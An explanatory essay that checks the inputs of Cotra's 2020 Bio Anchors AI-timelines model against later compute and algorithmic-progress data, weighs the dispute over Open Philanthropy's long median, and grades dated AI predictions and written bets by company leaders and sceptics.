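When a survey's median date looks wrong, graders can rarely tell which belief caused the error, because most respondents gave only dates. A quantitative model is easier to examine, since its author has to write down every assumption. Cotra's *Bio Anchors* report of 2020 was the best-known AI timelines model for the next few years, and there is now enough data to check its main inputs. Most were close, but one was wrong by enough to shift the result by most of a decade. People who agree on this still disagree about whether Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked, was at fault for believing her date, and whether her best-known critic did any better.

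### How Bio Anchors reaches a date

Cotra wanted to know when somebody could afford to train a transformative AI. She defined this as software that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, or 20–30% a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable. She measured computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train.

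Two things change each year in the model. Developers can afford more computation, because they spend more money and chips get cheaper. They also need less of it, because better algorithms get the same result with fewer operations. Training becomes affordable in the first year when

spending × FLOP per dollar ≥ FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms / gain from better algorithms since 2020

Nobody knew how much computation a transformative AI would need, so Cotra made six guesses based on biology, which she called "anchors". A forum thread that Yudkowsky started in December 2025, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, reproduces her median for each.

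| Anchor | Starting point | FLOP needed in 2020 | Time for better algorithms to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a human brain performs while growing up | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that plans over seconds | 10³¹ | 3 years |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that plans over an intermediate period | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years |
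| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that plans over years | 10³⁸ | 2 years |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 2 years |

Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them into one distribution. It put the chance that training would be affordable at 10% by 2032, 50% by 2053 and 78% by 2100. *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 explanation of the model, gives the first two dates as 2031 and 2052. A developer would still have to build the system once it was affordable, so the model implies slightly later dates for the AI itself.

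### The input that was wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) tries to explain why a model with such good assumptions now seems to have given such a late date. He relies on John Crox's 2025 report card, which graded a later model by Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy. Davidson had added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The two models share most of their inputs, so most of Crox's criticisms apply to both. Crox compared the inputs with Epoch AI's data for 2020–2025 and with projections of what AI companies planned to do next.

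| Growth each year | Expected | Epoch AI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in the largest training runs | About 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Gain from better algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute (the two multiplied together) | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The 2.8 is calculated from the other two expected figures. Alexander's text gives 3.6 as both the growth in effective compute that the forecasters expected and the actual growth in raw computation. This may be a coincidence. If it is a mistake, the exact size of the forecasting error would change, but algorithms would still be the largest part of it.

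Cotra did well on spending and chip prices. She more or less predicted the boom in data centres, which hardly anybody else did. One of her defenders in the 2025 thread pointed out that *Bio Anchors* forecast training runs costing $1 billion by 2025. In 2022, superforecasters expected the most expensive run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million even in 2050. Her model did not account for developers making each training run longer, which probably explains most of the smaller error in the table.

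The forecast for algorithms had much weaker support. Cotra warned readers that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, a model from 2012. The amount fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, with the computation needed halving every two to three and a half years. She reasoned that researchers can aim directly at a simple test but not at a transformative AI that does not exist yet.

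This reasoning was sensible but led in the wrong direction. Alexander reports that later research found that the speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold between tasks and is fastest on hard ones. Matching a 2012 image model had become an easy task, and researchers had already made most of the improvements they could, while far more remained to be made at the frontier. With a threefold gain each year, the required computation halves about every seven and a half months.

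A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a transformative AI needs twelve more orders of magnitude of effective compute than GPT-3 had. The time this takes is

years = 12 / log₁₀(yearly growth)

which gives 12 / 0.556 ≈ 21.6 years at 3.6-fold growth and 12 / 1.029 ≈ 11.7 years at 10.7-fold growth. Correcting one input at a time shows where the difference comes from.

| Assumption | Yearly growth | Years from 2020 | Date |
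|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs as expected | 3.6-fold | 21.6 | 2042 |
| Algorithms halve the requirement every 16 months, as in Cotra's source | 4.7-fold | 18.0 | 2038 |
| Only raw computation corrected | 4.7-fold | 17.9 | 2038 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 8.3-fold | 13.1 | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 11.7 | 2032 |

Correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone removes 8.5 of the roughly ten years of error. Cotra's decision to assume slower progress than her source had found accounts for only 3.6 of those 8.5 years. Most of the algorithmic error was already in the study she used, which is relevant to how much to blame her.

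The calculation gives 2042 rather than 2053 for the expected inputs, partly because it assumes constant growth. Cotra's model capped total algorithmic improvement at two to five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor, and assumed spending growth would slow as training runs took up more of the economy. Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's full model and got AGI in 2030. That date also depends on growth staying fast. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year until 2028 and 3.6-fold a year after that, the twelve orders of magnitude would take until late 2034.

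Alexander says that the 2030 date "matches the current vibes", meaning it is close to what well-informed people now expect. His verdict that 2053 was about twenty years too late relies on the same expectations. Crox's comparison of the inputs is much firmer evidence, because the growth in computation has already happened, while AGI, by most definitions, has not yet arrived.

### Why the strange anchors did less damage

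Many early critics attacked the anchors. The evolution anchor was easy to criticize because it adds up hundreds of millions of years of activity in animal brains and treats every animal except nematode worms as negligible. Alexander thinks these criticisms mattered little. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out, which left the average close to the anchor he finds most plausible, a brain-sized network that plans over hours or days. Keeping only that anchor barely changes the model's estimates.

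The same simple calculation gives a date for each anchor, starting from GPT-3's training run.

| Anchor | Date at 3.6-fold growth | Date at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

Faster growth narrows the range of dates from 23 years to about 12. It also reduces the effect of a wrong anchor. A tenfold error in the estimate of the computation needed moves the date by 1.8 years at the expected growth rate and by about one year at the actual rate.

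But Alexander slightly understates the effect of the time horizon when he says the differences hardly register. Moving from the short to the long horizon delays the date by nearly 13 years at the rate Cotra expected, more than the whole error from algorithms. The choice mattered little because her average landed near a reasonable value. Alexander admits he cannot tell whether it did so because averaging several guesses is a good method or because she was lucky.

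The right horizon is also unsettled. METR's measurements suggest that AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds, which makes the short-horizon anchor look too low. Alexander doubts that AGI will need to plan over years, because people can divide most projects into shorter tasks. He cites a guess by Kokotajlo's group that AI could begin serious self-improvement once it can handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months. If that guess is right, all three horizons were off by at least a factor of ten.

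### Right conclusions and right reasons

In December 2021, Yudkowsky attacked *Bio Anchors* in a long essay. He argued that the amount of computation in a brain is a poor guide to how much a machine needs, because engineers do not build things the way evolution does. He also expected somebody to discover a new method that would make the calculation irrelevant, much as advances in design made aeroplanes possible in the early twentieth century. He concluded that Cotra's median was too late.

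Yudkowsky's conclusion looks right at present, but the reason he stressed most does not. Alexander finds no new method of the kind Yudkowsky described, and says that progress has mostly followed measurable trends. The one break he identifies since 2020 came around 2024, when time horizons began to grow faster as developers let models reason for longer before answering. He considers this too small to count. That is a matter of judgement, since Abram, in his debate with Tsvi, treated the new training behind these models as a real change of method. Still, developers added this training to large language models already trained in the old way, so it did not make Cotra's calculation irrelevant.

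Yudkowsky also argued that AGI would arrive before the 2050s whether or not a new method appeared. Either deep learning, the approach behind current AI, could lead to AGI quickly, or it would take until the 2050s and researchers would probably find something better before then. Alexander gives him credit for this, and he deserves some. But the argument doesn't account for the possibility that deep learning stalls and nothing replaces it for decades, and Yudkowsky attached no probabilities to it. At best it supports "earlier than Cotra thinks", which covers every date from 2022 to 2052.

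The blogger nostalgebraist had nearly the opposite record. He argued that *Bio Anchors* was mostly an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper and more powerful chips, would continue. If chips keep getting cheaper for enough decades, almost any amount of computation becomes affordable. Alexander replies that the model is useful once people grant the assumption, because it calculates when the computation will be affordable. Developers also seem likely to reach AGI before Moore's law fails, so the issue has hardly mattered.

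nostalgebraist's broader point was that a complicated model can depend on one or two numbers that its author barely researched. One example, which he gave almost in passing, was the forecast for algorithms, which relied on a single paper about image recognition. He praised Cotra for being open about this but thought she had spent her time on the wrong parts of the model. A number of this kind did cause the trouble, though it wasn't the one he expected.

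Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, came closest to identifying the fault in Cotra's model. He expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for important rates instead of ranges. In the simple calculation above, raising the yearly gain from algorithms from 1.3-fold to threefold moves the date from 2042 to 2033. A model that included that range would have given early dates a much higher probability. Hobbhahn had two more years of data than Cotra, which makes his success less impressive, but he did not need the extra data to recommend ranges.

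One of Cotra's defenders argues instead that her dates were too late mainly because she left out how AI would speed up AI research. Davidson's model corrected this. The omission cannot explain much of the error so far, because Crox's data end in 2025 and Alexander thinks AI had barely begun to accelerate its own development by then. If METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic is right, the omission will matter more in the next few years than it did in the last five.

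### Was the long median a culpable error?

Yudkowsky (2025) opened the December thread by asking people to refute an accusation he had been making in private. He believed that Open Philanthropy and the surrounding effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, had held "bad AI timelines" and put the chance of an AI catastrophe much too low. He was as concerned with the power of these beliefs as with their accuracy, because he thought they had determined where funding went and kept better ones from being heard.

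His main example was Cotra's median of about 30 years. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that her report represented the organisation's view, and that his research group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), should expect funding decisions to follow from it. He was not a neutral judge, because MIRI had an interest in that money. But he said he would change his mind if he saw evidence that, before ChatGPT, people with shorter timelines or greater fears had decided where substantial sums went, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. Evidence that staff were free to disagree would not be enough.

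Yudkowsky also thought it was no defence that the organisation had publicly conceded a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. He considered such statements part of the harm, and compared them to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship announcing, while others try to get the passengers into lifeboats, that the ship has a 10% chance of going down within the week.

Much of what he said about the organisation's beliefs was correct. A researcher who had worked at a laboratory funded by Open Philanthropy agreed that "~30 year median timelines" was a fair summary for 2020, though it omitted a lot of detail. Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw the organisation's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, expected transformative AI slightly later than Cotra did. In 2021 he gave it a 50% chance by 2060 and at least 10% by 2036. He now puts the chance above 50% by about 2031, and he accepts that his earlier view may count as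 bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was.

Yudkowsky's charge was weaker when he extended it to effective altruists in Oxford. Toby Ord replied that in 2017 he had asked staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to draw their probability curves for AGI. The eight medians he listed were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle value is 2034, which was also Ord's own forecast. Eight colleagues are a small sample, and Ord released the figures only after the dates had begun to look good. But the participants did not see one another's curves, and most did not hold a 30-year median. The philosopher William MacAskill, whom Yudkowsky had named as a typical Oxford figure, said that his own timelines had been wrong and that he did not speak for the others.

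The institute's staff did not run Open Philanthropy, so these dates do not settle the question about money. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research addressed that question by quoting a 2016 statement in which Karnofsky gave AGI a better than 10% chance of arriving before 2036 and called this belief important to how highly he ranked the problem. Without that belief, Karnofsky would probably still have funded work on AI risk, but not as a top priority. Shlegeris also thought that most of the AI safety grants had targeted scenarios with shorter timelines and more danger than Yudkowsky described, partly because many staff believed money could achieve more in those scenarios.

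Shlegeris's evidence shows that the possibility of early AGI influenced the grants, but not that people with short median timelines controlled them. A 10% chance before 2036 is compatible with a median in the 2050s, and *Bio Anchors* gave about a 17% chance that training would be affordable by 2036. So Yudkowsky and Shlegeris were to some extent describing the same distribution. Yudkowsky thought a funder that expected AGI in 30 years would treat the early years as an afterthought, while Shlegeris thought the funder had planned mainly for those years.

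Yudkowsky replied that papers funded "just in case" tend to do more harm than good. He suspected that Open Philanthropy's grants attracted people who shared its views and encouraged others to write what it wanted to read. The researcher who had received its money remembered the opposite. He had once asked someone there for an opinion and got no answer, because the staff did not want grantees to adopt their beliefs. Both accounts come from people with personal experience of the organisation, and neither is much evidence of what was typical.

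Yudkowsky's complaint about publicity has better support. One participant recalled a private talk in 2018 by two people close to Open Philanthropy, who took short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy because they feared others would conclude that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. Davidson's model, which gave shorter timelines, appeared two months after ChatGPT. An engineer who worked on it said that the basic argument existed by December 2021 and that the report was nearly final well before ChatGPT. If so, Open Philanthropy did not commission the report in response to the change in mood after ChatGPT, but it still published nothing comparable in time to meet Yudkowsky's test.

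### Whether a weak model is better than none

The researcher who accepted the 30-year summary still thought that Open Philanthropy looked "great in retrospect". He considered *Bio Anchors* and its successors a bad way to predict timelines, but better than any other that had been tried. He conceded that one of the central ideas of *Bio Anchors* was "kind of crazy". To use the brain as a guide, Cotra had to assume that human inventions lag behind natural ones by a roughly similar amount in different fields. The main support for this assumption was an eight-page document that compared a few inventions with their natural counterparts. He would have trusted the idea more if somebody had added more examples and checked whether the gap was just as steady in 1950 or 2000.

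Another commenter questioned how much such an argument should change anyone's beliefs, since an unlikely model does not become more likely by being the clearest one available, and adding one doubtful hypothesis should barely move a forecast. The researcher answered that people who begin with almost no idea of when AGI will come can reasonably learn a lot from a rough estimate. This seems right if the estimate has some connection with reality, and Crox's check suggests that this one did. Adopting Cotra's distribution without widening it would still have been a mistake.

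Kokotajlo's experience also supports the model. He says he went through Cotra's spreadsheet, changed the inputs he disagreed with and got a median of about 2030. He considers his later work to build on hers. Yudkowsky saw this as proof that the method was useless. He argued that if the same model could produce 2030 or 2050, people must be starting with an intuition and finding numbers to fit it. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, although he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe.

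Crox's recalculation is less open to Yudkowsky's objection, because he took his inputs from measurements rather than choosing them to reach a preferred date. Even when a spreadsheet gives 2050 with one person's guesses and 2030 with another's, it can show which guess they need to check. Here that was the forecast of algorithmic progress, and in 2020 Cotra had found only two attempts to measure such progress. She could have searched harder and used a wider range. But even if she had used her main source's estimate without assuming slower progress, the simple calculation would have given 2038. That makes it hard to call the central estimate negligent, though the confidence attached to it is easier to criticise.

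Karnofsky defended the organisation's decisions separately from its dates. He compared a funder to a trader who can decide whether to buy a share, and how to limit the risk, without fully forecasting its price. He said he had spent considerable time asking what to do if AGI were ten, five or three years away. He also thought that following the advice of people with the shortest timelines would often have been worse, since many of them wanted to spend more on technical research and less on policy. Nobody can test this without knowing what the alternative grants would have achieved. His general point is sound, because a 10–50% chance of AGI by 2036, the range he considered reasonable, was enough to justify urgent work whatever the median was.

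He also said that he knew of very few people who had made equally specific forecasts that now look more accurate, though he gave Kokotajlo credit for one exchange. Many people had been confident of longer timelines, and some of those who expected shorter ones had been too confident. He found Yudkowsky's statements too vague to compare.

### Yudkowsky's dates and the year 2037

Yudkowsky has never published a probability distribution for AGI. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* had already criticised his forecasts from around 2000, so Cotra's defenders looked at his more recent implied forecasts. In his 2021 essay, he acknowledged that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median "well before 2050". Two of his other remarks suggest particular years.

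In 2017 Yudkowsky bet the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. *Biological Anchors* describes him as "not totally serious" about it, and he has warned people not to read the bet as a firm statement of his beliefs. Such bets are a poor guide to probabilities because the pessimist cannot collect after winning. They only make sense if the other side pays in advance, which makes them partly loans.

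In December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, he wrote on Twitter that AGI would not come from simply scaling ChatGPT and would take "surprisingly long". He added that parents conceiving a child then "may have a fair chance" of seeing it reach kindergarten, which would be in about September 2028. One commenter took "a fair chance" to mean 50%, which gives a median of late 2028 for AI killing everyone. The phrase could just as easily mean 30% or 70%, and he was trying to calm people when he used it.

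The commenter combined the two remarks into a median of 2028–2030 and compared it with Cotra's. So that both forecasts covered the same event, the commenter used the arrival of an AI that could kill everyone and then run the economy by itself, and guessed that Cotra in 2020 would have expected this in about 2056. Yudkowsky wins the comparison if such an AI arrives before 2037, and Cotra if it arrives later. The commenter gave it a 55% chance of arriving by 2037 and so considered Yudkowsky very slightly ahead.

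The commenter did not explain why the break-even year should be 2037. The midpoint between 2029 and 2056 is about 2042. Comparing ratios gives 2038, which is closer. Counting from 2020, Yudkowsky's implied wait was 9 years and Cotra's was 36, so a wait of 18 years would be twice as long as Yudkowsky implied and half as long as Cotra expected. An arrival in 2040 would therefore favour Yudkowsky if graders measured the error in years and Cotra if they measured it as a ratio. A proper score in bits would avoid this choice, but it needs a probability distribution from each of them, and only Cotra published one.

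Yudkowsky answered that he had never offered a rival date. He summarised his reply to Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know, your premises are clearly false". If she insisted on a direction for her error, he would say her timelines were too long. He thought it better to admit ignorance than to publish a detailed estimate built on false premises.

The commenter objected that Yudkowsky had strongly opposed the 2050 dates but hardly ever opposed very early ones, and was now treating people who had believed the 2050 dates as fools. That would be unfair if AGI came after 2037, the commenter reasoned, so Yudkowsky must be fairly confident that it will come sooner. Yudkowsky's reply protects him from the charge that his date was wrong, but it also weakens his claim to have been nearer than Cotra. He can earn credit for the direction by saying only that her forecast is too late, but his error cannot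 be compared with hers unless he gives a date.

The commenter thought Cotra might deserve another kind of credit. Amodei, Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo's group had all drawn attention to 2027, and if their dates prove much too early, her report will have been a useful counterweight. Cotra has since moved a long way towards their dates. By 2022, her median for transformative AI was 2040. In a later discussion, *AI Timelines*, she expected AI to be able to automate 99% of fully remote jobs in 13 years, while Kokotajlo expected four years and Erdil 40. More recently she has given a median of 2031 or 2032, though for a weaker milestone than transformative AI.

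Some participants thought it was too early to judge Cotra's original date. A commenter called titotal pointed out that nobody can know whether an AGI timeline was bad until AGI arrives. Matthew Barnett argued that people were forgetting what Cotra had set out to predict, which was AI that would make the economy grow by 20–30% a year. He noted that an economy growing that fast would double in less than four years, while most economists doubt that even 6% growth is possible this century. He still considers a median of about 2050 reasonable for such transformative AI, and his own is around 2045. Someone could therefore expect AI to outperform people at most office work by 2032 and still think Cotra's date was about right.

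## Bets and dated public claims by company leaders and sceptics

Yudkowsky avoided a direct comparison with Cotra by never naming a date. Company leaders and their best-known critics often name dates, usually in interviews, but rarely explain what would count as success. A few people have made bets with written terms. Most of the spoken claims whose dates have passed came true late or not at all, but the people who bet on slow progress have mostly lost so far.

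### 90% of the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei answered a question about AI and jobs at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. According to its transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he expected AI to be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. He added that it "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He said programmers would still have to decide what the software should do, how it should fit with other code and whether it was secure.

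He did not specify whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) reported the claim as 90% of "all the code produced", and a photo caption left out the "may". Ten months later, Fortune (2026) gave the time frame as six to nine months. Whether the prediction is judged correct depends heavily on which version a grader uses.

| Whose code | What AI was writing | Did the claim come true by September 2025? |
|---|---|---|
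| Everyone's | About 20–40% at most businesses in January 2026 | No, by a wide margin |
| Code merged at Anthropic | About 50% in October 2025 | No |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that people run once | Nearer 90% than 50% in October 2025 | Possibly |
| Code merged by certain Anthropic teams | About 90% in October 2025 | Possibly |

The Anthropic figures come from Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood Research forecaster who later doubled his estimate of the chance of automated AI research by 2028. His 50% figure, in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, is an informed estimate based on public statements and private talks with employees. "Merged" code is code that a company accepts into the shared base its staff use, and it is usually what people mean by how much code an engineer has written. The Information tested the industry-wide version of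 the prediction by asking Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, which gave it an F.

Amodei did not accept that he had been wrong. In September 2025 he said Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code, a range that left unclear whether his prediction had come true. Weeks later he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of the company's code, he narrowed the claim to "many teams". Journalists reported the first answer. This troubled Greenblatt more than the original miss did, which was reasonable because outsiders depend on AI companies for most of what they know about how AI is used inside them.

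The miss was moderate. Greenblatt read "three to six months" as roughly a 65% chance within six months, which left a 35% chance of a miss. He estimated that he had gained a little over one bit on Amodei, which means he had given a miss more than twice that probability and so had thought the claim less than 30% likely to come true.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026. The figure is conservative because the company cannot trace every line, and some of the rest is automatically generated code that no human typed. By November the share was above 90%. Claude therefore probably crossed Amodei's 90% threshold 14 to 20 months after he spoke, or somewhat earlier if the true share in May was well above 80%. He had predicted six months at most. In October 2025, Greenblatt guessed 9 to 15 months, which may also have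 been a little too short.

The claim about "essentially all" code is harder to grade, because Amodei said only that this "may" happen. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, reported that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, had not written any code for over two months. His experience is probably very different from that of most programmers.

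Even an exact figure for the share of code written by AI would not show how much AI helps. AI makes code easier to produce, so people produce more code of little value, and Greenblatt guessed that engineers who used AI to write 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive. A reader replied that good companies merge only code that somebody has checked, and that anything under a fourfold gain would be surprising. Anthropic's researchers have since reported a fourfold gain, which is probably too high, but the reader may prove closer than Greenblatt.

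### Powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic also predicted that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027. Amodei had described this in an essay as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such an AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could do anything a person can do on a computer, and could work alone for weeks. A company could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

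How confident Anthropic was depends on which document one reads.

| Source | Date given for powerful AI | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay, 2024 | As early as 2026 | "Could", and it might take much longer |
| Anthropic's blog, March 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | "We expect" |
| Anthropic's advice to the US government, March 2025 | Late 2026 or 2027 | "Could emerge as soon as" |
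| The same advice | Before January 2029 | "Will be built" |
| Amodei at the Council on Foreign Relations, March 2025 | Two, three or "maybe four" years away | "70 or 80 percent" |

The blog cited the essay as its source, but the essay made a much weaker claim. The only number in the table is for a window that runs until 2029. A critic who treats early 2027 as Anthropic's deadline is therefore relying on the company's boldest statement. Anthropic did publish that statement, though, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* cites Jack Clark's confirmation in September 2025 that the company still held something like that view.

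Greenblatt tried to turn the forecast into something people could check. He inferred that powerful AI could do virtually all AI research without human help, virtually all the remote scientific work of most companies it joined, and the vast majority of remote office jobs. If AI obviously cannot do any of these by the start of July 2027, he will count the forecast as false. In late 2025 he put the chance of its coming true at about 6%. He assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%, which gives

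Anthropic's gain if it comes true: log₂(0.50 / 0.06) ≈ 3.1 bits

Greenblatt's gain if it does not: log₂(0.94 / 0.50) ≈ 0.9 bits.

To avoid waiting until 2027, he also worked out what 2026 would have to look like if Anthropic was right. He compressed the remaining events of the *AI 2027* story into about 60% of the time.

| Date | Speed of Anthropic's research engineers | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
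| March 2026 | 1.8 times normal | Most tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | – | All or nearly all research engineering |
| February 2027 | – | All or nearly all AI research |
| March 2027 | – | Powerful AI |

Greenblatt himself expected December 2026 to look like the row for March. He based this mainly on METR's trend, which implied time horizons of 16 hours at 50% success and three hours at 80% by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview had reached both by May. He had also expected time horizons about four times as long as METR's on tasks whose results were easy to check. By April, Redwood Research put them at around 20 times as long.

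Later evidence was worse for him. He had estimated that engineers working ten times as fast would speed up AI progress by only about 70%. The AI Futures Project derived an acceleration of the same size from METR's November report on Anthropic. If both estimates are right, Anthropic's engineers are already past the row for September. Both estimates are shaky, though, and most of METR's evidence is secret. The rows for December and February also require much more than speed. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic conceded that Claude still lagged well behind people in choosing which goals to pursue.

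At the start of December 2026 the forecast is still open, and it has fared better than Greenblatt expected. Amodei wrote that powerful AI could prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels, and the evidence on that description is mixed. In *AI #196* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, with a proof that a computer can check. He also calls AI "remarkably bad" at writing.

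According to Vedomosti's *Anthropic отложила обучение новой модели Claude до января 2027 года* (2026), a Russian press report, Anthropic has decided to postpone training its next Claude model until January 2027 and move more than 100 employees to safety work. If powerful AI depends on that model, the model would have to be ready within about six months of the start of training to meet Greenblatt's deadline.

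Amodei's dates seem to have slipped a little. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer", which implies a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028. He has told Patel that progress went about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". The blog's forecast covered less than two years, so an error of that size could double the wait, though it would be remarkably small in a forecast of the next century.

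Others at the company remain at least as confident. The AI Futures Project noted in April that some AI company researchers it respected were "doubling down" on short forecasts. UNIAN's *Доведеться жити на виплати* reports that in November the Anthropic safety researcher Tao Lin personally forecast that superhuman AI could arrive within 15 months, or by early 2028. Clark went further in a lecture covered by Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026), declaring that "the singularity is here", by which he meant that AI had begun to speed up discovery. Nobody can grade this claim because it has no threshold, and it is no substitute for the conditions that Amodei set out in 2024.

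### Musk's moving year and Hinton's radiologists

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has given several dates for when AI would be smarter than people. In 2020 he thought it would be vastly smarter in less than five years. In 2024 he said AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human by 2025. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at Yudkowsky's institute who reviews AI predictions every year, marked the 2024 prediction "mostly false" in *2025 in AI predictions*. She found it hard to grade because AI is far better than people at some things and worse at others.

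In 2025 Musk said that superintelligence, which he defined as AI smarter than any human at anything, might come that year and would come the next year "for sure". Less than a month of 2026 remains, and current AI does not meet his definition because it still writes badly. If "for sure" means 99%, he is about to score 6.6 bits worse, under logarithmic scoring, than a sceptic who gave the event a 3% chance. Forecasters can honestly push their dates back, but Musk's forecast for 2026 left almost no chance that superintelligence would come later.

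Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made a narrower mistake. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do the job better within five years, though it might take ten. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists, who also choose scans, carry out procedures and talk to patients and other doctors. In 2025 Hinton said that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He had treated one task as the whole job, and the easiest way to misread Amodei's 90% is to do the same.

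### Do the sceptics do better?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known critic of current AI, has a good record on predictions that set a date and a threshold. He and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, agreed on ten difficult tasks for AI, and Marcus predicted that no single system would manage more than four of them by the end of 2025. Taylor judged him correct and thought AI could perhaps do one. For 2026, Marcus predicted that household robots would be "all demo and very little product".

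Marcus's broader claims are harder to credit. In March 2022 he published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". GPT-4 came out a year later, and scores on most of the tests in the surveys and scenarios above rose steeply afterwards. Marcus can answer that he was writing about reliability and reasoning, where models did keep making strange mistakes. But the essay gave no date or measure, so there is no way to calculate how wrong it was, and Marcus should not get credit for precision that only his later predictions had.

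In 2023 Taylor, another sceptic, predicted that language models in 2025 would still fail at some puzzle that people would find easy. The puzzle would be similar to one she had written about a 20-word sequence with particular repetitions. She later marked this prediction false and wrote that she had underestimated progress, especially from models that reason before answering.

Her review covers 12 predictions that various people made about 2025. She marked one correct (Marcus's), one partly correct, and ten false or probably false. Nine of those ten overestimated what AI would do. One forecaster expected AI to score 75% on a very hard exam, but the best model cited in her review scored 37.2%. Another thought the AI agent Manus would be able to replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months.

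Taylor warns that this is a convenience sample, which makes it weaker evidence against short timelines than it looks. People who expect striking developments are more likely to make striking predictions about the next year. Respondents to the AI Digest survey, who also mostly had short timelines, slightly underestimated test scores for the same year. The difference suggests that the claims people notice are much bolder than the forecasts people with short timelines give in surveys.

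Some of the missed forecasts also look less wrong a year later. One forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. There are seven of these mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar reward, and the Riemann hypothesis is one of them. If Claude's proof of it stands, the forecaster was wrong about the company and early by less than a year.

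Two of the predictions Taylor collected for 2026 have done well. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, expected models to work alone for a full eight-hour day by the middle of the year. METR estimates at least 16 hours at 50% success, which meets his prediction, but only three hours at 80%, which does not. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, thought it likely that world-class AI mathematicians would emerge within a year. He was right or slightly early: Vedomosti reports that in September 2026 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, warned in an open letter that language models had in the past few months become able to solve major open problems in many areas. The sceptics did best in 2025, so judging the predictions only up to then would have underrated the optimists.

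### Bets with written terms

Both sides of a bet have to agree on the event, the date and often the judge before either knows the answer. The odds they accept also show how confident they are. Someone who risks $3 to win $1 needs to believe she has at least a 75% chance of winning.

| Bet | Terms | State |
|---|---|---|
| Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu against all comers, 2022 | Up to $1,000 at even odds that no more than one of a list of AI milestones would happen by the start of 2026; a version running to 2030 gave them 3:1 odds | Both conceded in 2023 |
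| Bryan Caplan against Barnett, 2023 | Caplan bet that no AI would get an A on five of six of his economics exams by January 2029 | GPT-4 got an A on one within months, and Caplan expected to lose |
| Marcus against Brundage, 2024 | If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity; if not, Brundage gives $20,000 | Open |
| Besiroglu against the mathematician Daniel Litt, 2025 | Besiroglu gets 3:1 odds that within five years AI can write papers good enough for a top journal, for at most $100,000 each | Open |
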